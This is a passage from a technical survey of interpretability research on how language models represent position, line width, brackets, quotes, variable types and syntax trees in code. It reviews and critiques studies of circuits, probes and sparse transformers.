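The rotary version had similar breaks, so learned position vectors were not the cause.

A small model that Song and Zhong trained on Shakespeare is a better comparison than GPT-2, which is larger and uses longer tokens. Like the addition model, it reads one character at a time, and it reached 84% on Wikipedia text. The addition model's inputs were also at most 33 characters long, so ten frequencies cover almost a third of the available range, compared with 2% for GPT-2's 512 tokens. Given that difference, the addition model's encoding of position seems even less smooth than the 50% alone would indicate. The experiment is good evidence that training data can change how a model represents position.

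It is weaker evidence about why the model fails on short numbers. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness hinders arithmetic, but they didn't test whether smoothing the curve would improve accuracy. The model never saw a short number in training, so it might have failed even with a smooth curve.

Song and Zhong didn't train a model on code alone, so their experiment shows only that a corpus effect is possible for code. BLOOM's curve is smooth, but its training data combined 12 programming languages with 45 natural ones. Ordinary code seems unlikely to cause the same breaks, because the 17th token of a program can be almost anything, while each position in `a+b=c` can hold only certain symbols. Rigid formats such as fixed-width data files might cause them.

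Averaging by token index also hides much of the layout that matters in code. In `total`, the 17th token is the third in its line, but in another file it could be anywhere in a line. Column and line number therefore largely average out of $\mathrm{pos}_t$ and remain in the residual, which Song and Zhong left mostly unexplored.

### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied the prediction of line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width, a task that depends on the column. Models encounter such text in emails, court rulings and source code. The team stripped the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model from Anthropic, inferred the width from context and usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

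In one prompt with a line width of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely continuation, " aluminum.", needs ten more. It doesn't fit, so the next token should be a line break. To predict this, Haiku needs the current column, the line width and the length of the word it would otherwise write.

Haiku's embeddings already contain the length of each token. Five attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, use these lengths to estimate the column, which is the number of characters since the last line break. At the start of a line, each head attends to the previous line break, and after a few tokens it spreads its attention over recent ones. One head switches after about four tokens and then covers the previous four to eight. The amount of attention on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output converts this to characters at about four per token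 and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Together, the five heads predict the column with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Eleven heads from layers 0 and 1 reach 0.97.

A linear probe after layer 1 reaches 0.985, but the count doesn't lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisted curve, which they call a manifold. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and the stretches get longer as the count increases. The representation is somewhat imprecise, since probes with one class per count had a typical error of five characters.

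A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It can keep 150 values apart without very long vectors, and an attention head can rotate it.

**The comparison.** Each line-break token carries a count of the characters in the line it ends. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compute a key from this width and a query from the current column. Their matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that

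$$q(\text{column})\cdot k(\text{width}) \ \text{ is largest when } \ \text{width} - \text{column} \approx \varepsilon$$

for a small offset $\varepsilon$. The head then attends strongly to the line break as the line approaches its limit, whatever the width. Several heads work with different offsets. With only the first of them, Haiku could hardly distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but their combined output separates all the relevant values. Features for an approaching boundary appear at about a third of the model's depth.

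About 90% of the way through Haiku's layers, the average vectors for the number of characters remaining are nearly perpendicular to those for the length of the next word. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit on the line from words that need a line break. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line-break position above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

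Two kinds of intervention support this account. When the researchers removed the main directions of the character count from one early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with the average for a different count. It was enough to change six dimensions in three early layers, at two tokens, to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar interventions on the number of characters remaining also worked.

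In a third test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. Some of Haiku's counting heads attended to it, and the line-break prediction got worse. The string appears in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, the relevant text can start after `@@` instead of at the line break, which seems to be why these heads attend to it. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried worsened the prediction only moderately. The few that worsened it most included `>>`, `}}` and `||`, which are also common in code. This suggests that code in the training data shaped how Haiku counts characters even in prose, but testing this would require a comparable model trained without code.

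Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and patching, but made little progress. They had been probing for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the right quantities by using the learned features.

### Do open models count in the same way?

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication from the company T-Tech, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and probed seven open models for the column:

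| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variation captured by three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, but two details differ. The best layer is never one of the first two, and three directions capture about as much variation as six do in Haiku. The second difference may be partly due to the data, because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths and the replication used only one.

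A model can predict line breaks poorly even when a probe can read the count well. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but Pythia-410m predicts 63.8% of line breaks correctly and Pythia-160m predicts 36.1%. Gemma-3 models get 63.9% to 75.1% right, although the probe does poorly on the Gemma-3 model in the table. This may be because a linear probe is a bad fit for a curved representation.

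GPT-2 models reach only 12.3% to 19.7%, even though the largest is bigger than Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data and its formatting are responsible. That's plausible, since a model can't learn to wrap text if its training data contains little wrapped text. But the two families also differ in tokenizer and positional encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

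The replication only measured correlations. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added causal tests in Llama-3.1-8B. It also found the best probe at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a spiral curve in three main directions. Removing those directions at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters in text of width 150, while removing three random directions had no effect.

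In the same study, Todd and colleagues also removed three directions they had found by training probes for the count and for an idealised spiral. This did little harm at widths up to 150, so directions that predict the count well aren't necessarily the ones the model depends on.

They then trained a small set of additional weights in layers 0 to 5 to bring the hidden states closer to the ideal spiral, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. When they copied only the three improved spiral coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, but copying the entire layer-5 hidden state reproduced the full gain. Training on the spiral must therefore have also improved something outside those three dimensions.

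The spiral may be partly a product of the measurement. Todd and colleagues analysed counts up to 150 characters and estimate that the spiral completes one turn in about 155. T-Tech found almost the same period in Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three separately trained models are unlikely to share a natural period of 155 characters, so the period probably reflects the range that the researchers analysed. An ideal spiral explains 69% of the variation at counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extends to 300.

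A similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also works on strings that look more like code. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as a sentence nears a requested length. The same heads work when the model must infer the length from earlier examples. The researchers gave the model two random strings of 30 to 50 characters in backticks, followed by a third. At the closing backticks of the first two, they inserted hidden states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The keys and queries of these heads lie on aligned curves, as in Haiku's boundary heads.

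### Indentation, columns and line numbers in code

Direct tests of these three quantities in code models are hard to find. The linebreak studies come closest to testing columns, because the number of characters since the last line break is the column. But all of them used wrapped prose, where a line ends because the next word doesn't fit. In code, a line usually ends because a statement does, and the column matters most at the start of the line, where it gives the indentation. A model that counts characters as Haiku does could in principle get the indentation from the same curve, but whether code models do this is an open question.

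The closest evidence from hidden states about line numbers comes from tables. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that respond to particular Markdown table rows or columns, and in larger tables the row and column indices form curves similar to the one for character counts. A row index is a kind of line number, though a table marks its rows and columns much more regularly than a program marks its lines.

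*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) compared prompts without line numbers, with a separate list of line positions, and with numbers written into the code. In the basic setting, the share of review comments that pointed to a valid line was 90.5% without numbers, 92.7% with the separate list, and 91.1% with numbers in the code. Models can therefore usually name an existing line without printed numbers, but the measure counts a line as valid even if it's the wrong one. This evidence is only behavioural and reveals little about whether the hidden states contain an accurate line count.

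The nearest test for indentation is a task in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022), which trains linear probes on every layer of several code models to predict depth in the syntax tree. This depth is related to indentation depth but differs from it. In `s = s + p` from `total`, every token has an indentation depth of 2, but the second `s` is one level deeper in the tree than the first because it is inside the addition. A probe could learn such differences within a line without representing indentation.

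A direct probe for indentation would also have to account for tokenization. If a tokenizer merges a line break with the spaces after it, that token reveals the indentation, and a probe on it would succeed even at the embeddings. Later tokens in the line would be a better test, because a probe on them could succeed only if the model had carried the indentation forward or if the tokens themselves indicated it, as `return` often does because it appears inside a function.

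## How does a model track brackets, quotes and variable names?

Predicting the next token in a program often requires information from much earlier in the code, such as which quote mark opened a string, how many brackets are still open, or what kind of value a variable holds. Researchers have found circuits that some models use to track this information. A circuit is the set of model parts that carry out one behaviour, plus the connections between them if researchers have traced them. The most detailed circuits for code come from small models that OpenAI trained to have very few connections.

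### Models with few connections

In ordinary, dense transformers, almost all weights are nonzero, so a neuron in an MLP can read from and write to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with mostly zero weights. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron ends up with few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

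The training text consisted of 35 billion tokens of Python that two OpenAI models had generated, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they didn't test what happens without it.

They wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Nodes that are off stay at their average value over the training data. The switches minimise

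$$\text{task loss} + c\cdot(\text{number of nodes left on})$$

where $c$ is the price of keeping a node. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When the team switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least under this method of removing nodes.

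### Closing a string

A string that starts with `("` has to end with `")`, and one that starts with `('` has to end with `')`. Each of these two-character sequences is a single token.

In the first layer, two MLP neurons turn the embedding of the opening token into two signals in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call one a quote detector, because it is positive at both kinds of opening token, and the other a quote-type classifier, which is positive at `("` and negative at `('`. A single attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head's query is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote regardless of the words in between.

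Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and four later tokens each get 0. The softmax then gives the quote a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or 99%. If the classifier outputs +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head writes about +0.99 or −0.99 at the last token. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no role in this task. The constant query is also a simplification, since fixing it at one value for all the training data increased the model's loss by about 18% of the increase caused by removing the head's output.

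The type of quote is available at the opening token from the first layer, but this circuit doesn't bring it to the end of the string until layer 10. Probes at the two tokens could therefore first detect the quote type at very different layers.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a flat list such as `[5, 3` with `]` and a nested list such as `[[5, 3` with `]]`. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that does this without keeping an exact count.

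The embedding of `[` produces an open-bracket signal. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it gives every token the same weight and simply averages the signal over the context:

$$d_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens so far, and $b_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. The head writes this average to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then promotes `]]` only if the average is above a threshold.

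With a threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |

These numbers are illustrative, but no threshold can separate the long nested list from the flat list, because they have the same average. With a threshold of 0.15, the rule is correct for flat lists of 7 or more tokens and for nested lists of up to 13 tokens with two opening brackets.

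The threshold comes from the softmax. Each head in this model has an attention sink, a learned constant $a$ that takes up attention without passing on any information. The share of attention that goes to actual tokens is

$$w = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{a}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. The layer-4 head uses the average as its query, so the scores rise with it. Suppose every score is 100 times the average and the sink is 17.3. With ten tokens, an average of 0.20 sends 99% of the attention to actual tokens, while an average of 0.10 sends less than 1%. The head therefore works almost like a switch.

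Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict errors. Putting the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` before a flat list made the model output `]]`, as expected. When they lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements, the averaged signal shrank and the model's output changed to `]`. This happened in the unpruned model, so the pruning method did not cause the failure.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average over the context too, but Gao and colleagues did not trace their circuits, and the failures could have other causes, such as a lack of long nested lists in the training data. The result is therefore better evidence that the models share a weakness than that they use the same circuit.

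The training data might explain why the model uses averaging. If most lists in the data are short and at most two levels deep, averaging usually gives the right answer. Transformers can learn more reliable methods when they only have to predict brackets, as Menon and colleagues' small models did. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the sparse model on more long or deeply nested lists.

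The circuit above is also simplified. Attention in layer 3 amplifies the same signal, but Gao and colleagues replaced that step by rescaling the output of layer 2. The six channels in their description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

### Following a variable

A variable that starts as `current = set()` can later take `.add`, while one that starts as `current = ""` can take `+=`. To choose between them, the sparse model has to find out how the variable was set up. Gao and colleagues believe that it does this in two hops:

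1. At the token `set()` or `""`, a head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies in the name `current`.
2. When `current` appears again later, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. It matches the copy stored at `set()` or `""` and brings the type to the later token.

The causal mask makes the first hop necessary. The first `current` comes before its value, so it can't receive the type, and the value has to receive the name instead. This fits the finding by Vasson and colleagues that probes do badly at a variable's own name and much better at the end of the statement.

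Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the other two. It uses seven attention channels with 100 connections to the rest of the network. They traced it on a task where the variable is always called `current`, so a circuit that handles arbitrary names might need more parts.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies longer chains of assignments in a dense transformer with 12 layers and 38 million parameters. Each program has 17 lines, such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and the model must give the value of one variable at the end. Finding that value takes up to four steps, and other assignments are distractors. The trained model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

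To trace the answer, they replaced the `8` with another number and copied hidden states from the changed run into the original one. In most programs, the number moved along the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments, from the `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the query. Different attention heads between layers 6 and 9 handled most of these steps, and heads in layer 11 moved the result to the output. For the longest chains of assignments, the effect of copying hidden states disappeared partway along, so the explanation is incomplete for those chains.

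The training programs shaped what this model learned. Its accuracy first jumped from 12% to 56% when it learned to answer with the number from the first or second line, which was often right because the program generator tended to put the starting values of long chains there. The model learned the general method later, but that didn't fully replace the shortcut. In the final model, if a chain of two or more steps starts on the first line, an early layer still moves the number straight to the end of the program.

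### Variable types across languages

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, looked for attention heads that connect variables to their types in three larger dense models: Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They generated programs in Python, Java and Go. In each model, they found heads where the highest attention weight from the variable's name went to the token for its type in every program, across all three languages.

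They then trained classifiers to predict a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. The classifiers were 72% to 100% accurate on a language they hadn't been trained on. North and colleagues conclude that the models represent types independently of the language. But the heads may instead copy the word for the type, since words such as `int` are the same in all three languages. A stronger test would use variables whose types have different names in each language.

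Setting the output of these heads to zero reduced accuracy on languages that the classifiers hadn't been trained on to between 20% and 75%. On their own language, all nine classifiers had been perfect, and the effect varied a lot:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 98% | 91% |

North and colleagues suggest that models may translate other languages into a Python-like form internally, because turning off these heads hurt Python more than Java in every model. This table is weak evidence for that. In Java, the type comes right before the name, as in `int x`, so any head that copies the previous token could still supply the type. The study also doesn't compare the drop with the effect of turning off random heads, so it's unclear how much of it is specific to these heads.

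The paper's abstract also mentions function scope, but the experiments cover only variable types, and the paper leaves scope to future work. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the models track which function a variable belongs to.

### Completing a docstring

A docstring is the text at the start of a Python function that explains what it does, and it often lists the function's arguments in order. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced how a small model predicts the next argument. The model has no MLPs, only attention heads. In this example, it should continue with `count`:

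```python
def report(unit, width, price, count, label):
    """Print a report.

    :param width: the column width
    :param price: the price in euros
    :param
```

The circuit finds the last argument in the docstring, `price`, and then the argument that follows it in the definition. Extra arguments such as `unit` rule out simpler methods. For instance, matching the third docstring line with the third argument would give `price`. In the table, head 1.4 is head 4 of layer 1, counting from zero:

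| Head | Token it writes to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `price` in the docstring | records that the previous token is `param` |
| 1.4 | last `param` | finds the word after the previous `param` and copies `price` |
| 1.4 | comma after `price` in the definition | copies `price` from the token before |
| 2.0 | `count` in the definition | copies `price` from the comma |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | last `param` | match the two copies of `price` and bring over `count` |

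Each stage depends on an earlier one. The heads in layer 3 can find `count` only because layer 2 has marked it as the word after `price`, and layer 2 gets that information from layer 1. At a comma, head 1.4 copies from the last few tokens, while at `param` it searches for an earlier `param`.

That search has two matches, because `width` also follows a `param`. Head 1.4 attends more to the more recent one, using position information from head 0.4. Head 0.4 gives all tokens about the same score, so under the causal mask, later positions spread their attention over more tokens and give each one less weight. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns between the two words, head 1.4's attention changed accordingly, whereas swapping the model's position vectors changed little. A similar weakening as the context grows makes the bracket circuit fail on long lists, but here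 the model uses it to track position.

The circuit explains only part of the model's performance. The full model picked the right argument 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. With only the circuit's eight heads working normally, the model was right 42% of the time. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, although their roles are mostly unclear. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads reduce accuracy.

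Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) later recovered much of this circuit automatically in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. However, they concluded that heads 0.2 and 0.4 were not relevant on docstring prompts, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also omitted them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original account. Heimersheim and Janiak tested heads by swapping in activations from prompts with different argument names but the same layout. Position and the word `param` are the same in both prompts, so these heads' outputs barely change and the test can't detect their role. Gao and colleagues replaced nodes with averages partly to avoid this problem.

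The model learned this even though only about 4 billion of its 22 billion training tokens were Python, according to Neel Nanda, who trained it. A similar attention-only model with three layers couldn't do the task, and Nanda suggests it may have lacked data or capacity. But three-layer models with MLPs could, so the small share of Python can't be the whole explanation.

### How much carries over to large dense models?

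Small and sparse models are good evidence of what a transformer can learn from Python, but weaker evidence of what a large dense model does, because dense models seem to use many overlapping mechanisms for tasks that a sparse model solves with one.

The best comparison with the bracket circuit is how Code Llama 7B closes parentheses. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) gave the model 168 unfinished lines such as `print(str(str(12`, which needs `)))`. They converted the hidden state after each layer into token scores, as the model normally does only after the last layer. The correct answer typically reached first place at layer 25 of 32 when it was two parentheses, but only in the final layers when it was three or four. Two attention heads, one in layer 27 and one in layer 30, attended mainly to a function call that was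 still open. The layer 30 head promoted the right number of parentheses, but the layer 27 head always promoted two.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, extended this to seven models and four versions of the task, with one to four missing parentheses. They checked which heads and neurons favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time. Of Code Llama's 1,024 heads, 27 did so in one version, six in two, and only the layer-30 head in all four. On its own, that head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. Many other heads and neurons promote several answers at once and add noise.

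Some models, including every GPT-2 model, failed every prompt with four missing parentheses. When Rai and colleagues increased the influence of the most reliable parts, some of these models went from 0% to about 100% accuracy. The models therefore already had parts that favoured the right answer, but other parts outweighed them. In contrast, the sparse model fails on long lists because its depth signal becomes too weak.

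Code Llama started from Llama 2, which has the same number of heads and neurons, but none of Llama 2's work in more than two versions. Training on code may have produced Code Llama's layer-30 head, though Code Llama also had more training overall. The total number of specialised parts is less clear evidence for an effect of code. Code Llama has 852 neurons that work in one version and Llama 2 has 391, but Pythia 6.9B, a general model, has 1,893.

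Rai and colleagues examined only the parts that act directly on the output, so it is unknown how the layer-30 head gets its information. Code Llama might use an average, as the sparse model does, or a quite different method.

Even in a sparse model, a small circuit may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and also found smaller circuits than in a dense model on most tasks. But pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes even for a nonsense task, continuing with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes. In one case, an attention head that attended strongly to the name in the full model attended equally to all tokens in the pruned one.

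Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori thinks averages may be more faithful. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because it correctly predicted new errors in the unpruned model. The variable circuit has no comparable test, so it deserves more caution.

To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate hidden states between them. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model has directions that can be used to influence both properties. They don't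 show that separately trained models develop the same circuits, because the team trained the sparse model to match the dense one.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing dense models further so that they used fewer attention links. In OLMo-7B, a general language model, only 0.44% of the links remained active, and its loss rose slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29. Circuits in the sparser models had up to 100 times fewer connections. Much of the attention in a dense model therefore seems unnecessary, although the extra training may have replaced the original circuits instead of uncovering them.

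Training large sparse models from scratch is impractical for now. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Most of what existing sparse models do is also still unexplained. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) used language models to write and check a description of when each weight matters. This worked for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Gao and colleagues have released their models, and a later project, CSP-Atlas, uses one of them.

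## Do the layers contain the syntax tree?

A bracket circuit tracks one feature of a program, while the syntax tree describes all of its constructs together. Whether the layers contain this tree depends on whether a probe has to recover the type of construct a token belongs to, the number of steps between two tokens in the tree, or the whole tree with its shape and labels. A probe can do well on types and distances and still produce a wrong tree. In small models that read in both directions, probes have recovered much of the tree. For left-to-right models such as Code Llama, the evidence is mostly limited to types and relations between pairs of tokens.

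### Which construct a token belongs to

A bracket or a name, unlike a keyword, can belong to many kinds of construct. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore labels tokens by the type of their parent node in the syntax tree. An opening bracket gets the label "parenthesized expression" in an `if` condition and "argument list" in a method call. There are 36 such labels for Java and 33 for C and C++.

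Probes trained on every layer of seven models scored higher with depth in most of them. Scores for CodeT5's encoder peaked at about layer 10 of 12. Scores for Code Llama and StarCoder, which process code from left to right, also rose with depth and then levelled off. The layers therefore seem to add information about a token's role that its embedding lacks. But each probe was a small neural network with its own attention layer, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe could recover the role.

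*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) instead trains a linear probe on each layer to predict a token's node type, such as a function definition or a loop.

### How far apart two tokens are

In 2022, Wan and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. For each layer, they calculated the Spearman correlation between predicted and true tree distances, which is 1 if both put all pairs of tokens in the same order. These are the results for Python:

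| Hidden states | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, embeddings | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

Layer 5 of 12 was the best in both models. The paper also gives CodeBERT's score at that layer as 84%. The embeddings already do fairly well, probably because tokens that are close in the text are often close in the tree. The layers add about 0.25 to the embeddings' score.

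A correlation of 0.85 is not enough to rebuild the tree reliably. It only measures order, and a probe that confuses two steps with three can attach a token to the wrong construct.

Ma and colleagues doubt that tree distance is the right target. In one of their examples, the variables `a` and `b` in a condition are two steps apart in the tree, and the `a` in a later return statement is four steps from the first `a`. Yet CodeBERT's vectors for the two `a`s are closer (a distance of 65.8) than those for `a` and `b` (85.5). This is a weak objection to the structural probe, because they compared entire hidden states, which also contain the token's identity. The probe can use its matrix to discard the identity before measuring distance.

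In their alternative, node-pair prediction, they divided each tree into small subtrees and trained a probe to decide whether two pieces of code came from the same subtree. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CodeBERT and the three other smaller models scored above 0.7 at various layers and did best at layers 2 to 4. Code Llama, StarCoder and CodeT5+ did best at layers 4 and 5, although Code Llama has 32 layers and StarCoder has 40. Scores for those two models rose again at the last layer.

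Pieces from the same subtree also tend to be close in the text, and models have position information from early on. Part of the early peak may therefore reflect position rather than syntax. Ma and colleagues describe the task as reconstructing the tree, but they score each pair separately, and mostly correct decisions about pairs may not form a tree.

### Does attention follow the tree?

Wan and colleagues also looked for syntax in the attention weights. They counted two tokens as related if the tokens had the same parent node in the syntax tree and weren't neighbours in the text. For each head, they took the weights above 0.3 and calculated what share connected related tokens. The heads with the highest shares were in the deeper layers, reaching 67% in layer 11 of CodeBERT and 59% in layer 12 of GraphCodeBERT.

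Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, showed how much this depends on the threshold. Only 0.14% of CodeBERT's attention weights are above 0.3, partly because a token's weights add up to one, so at most three can exceed 0.3. Still, Wan and colleagues measured only whether a head's strongest links are syntactic, so a head could score well while missing most of a program's syntactic links.

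Anand and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 0.05, the best head in any layer covered at most about 40% of syntactic relations. Coverage in CodeBERT and similar models fell in the deeper layers, where Wan and colleagues had found the closest match. Different heads may cover different relations, so a whole layer could cover more than 40%. Anand and colleagues also note that heads with high precision often just attend to the next token. That probably doesn't explain the 67%, because Wan and colleagues excluded neighbouring tokens.

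### Turning a tree into numbers

To get from pairs of tokens to a tree, Wan and colleagues used a simple splitting method that needs no training. They measured how much the attention patterns of neighbouring tokens differ, split the program where the difference was largest, and repeated this within each part. The resulting trees had F1 scores of 45 out of 100 for CodeBERT and 51 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 26 for trees that always branch to the right. The scores are hard to interpret because the method produces binary trees without labels, and the comparison with the real tree includes a random choice of tokens.

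Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, keep the idea of splitting between neighbouring tokens, but they train a probe and include the labels. Take the expression `price * 2 + fee`. In its syntax tree, an addition contains a multiplication, a plus sign and `fee`. The method first converts this into a binary tree by adding unlabelled nodes, written ∅, wherever a node has more than two children:

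```
addition
├─ multiplication
│  ├─ price
│  └─ ∅:  *  2
└─ ∅:  +  fee
```

If a node has only one child, the method merges the two and keeps both labels. If a chain of single children ends in a token, as with the `break` of a break statement, the method deletes the chain and attaches its label to the token. All these changes are reversible.

Three lists then describe the binary tree. For each gap between neighbouring tokens, $d$ gives the height of the lowest node that contains both tokens, and $c$ gives that node's label:

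| Gap | `price` and `*` | `*` and `2` | `2` and `+` | `+` and `fee` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $c$ | multiplication | ∅ | addition | ∅ |

The list $u$ contains the labels attached to single tokens. It is empty for this expression, but a `break` would have the entry "break statement".

To rebuild the tree, the method first splits the expression at the largest value in $d$, the 3 between `2` and `+`. The top node is therefore an addition that joins `price * 2` and `+ fee`. Within `price * 2`, the largest value is the 2 between `price` and `*`, and splitting there gives the multiplication. Removing the ∅ nodes restores the original tree. Only the ranking of the values matters, so (5, 2, 9, 1) would produce the same tree.

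### Finding the tree in the hidden states

The probe has to predict $d$, $c$ and $u$ from one layer's hidden states. It first multiplies each hidden state by a matrix $B$, whose rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. This projects the hidden state onto a smaller subspace, which Hernández López and colleagues call the syntactic subspace. For the gap between tokens $i-1$ and $i$, the prediction is

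$$\hat d_i = \lVert Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i\rVert^2$$

To predict the gap's label, the probe takes the dot product of $Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i$ with a learned vector for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest product. It predicts a single token's label the same way from $Bh_i$.

Training minimises the sum of three losses and a penalty:

$$L_d + L_c + L_u + \lambda\lVert BB^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2$$

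$L_c$ and $L_u$ penalise wrong labels, and the last term keeps the rows of $B$ perpendicular and at length 1. The loss for the heights compares all pairs of gaps:

$$L_d = \sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{sign}(d_i - d_j)(\hat d_i - \hat d_j)\bigr)$$

For two gaps of different heights, this is zero if the predictions are in the right order and differ by at least 1.

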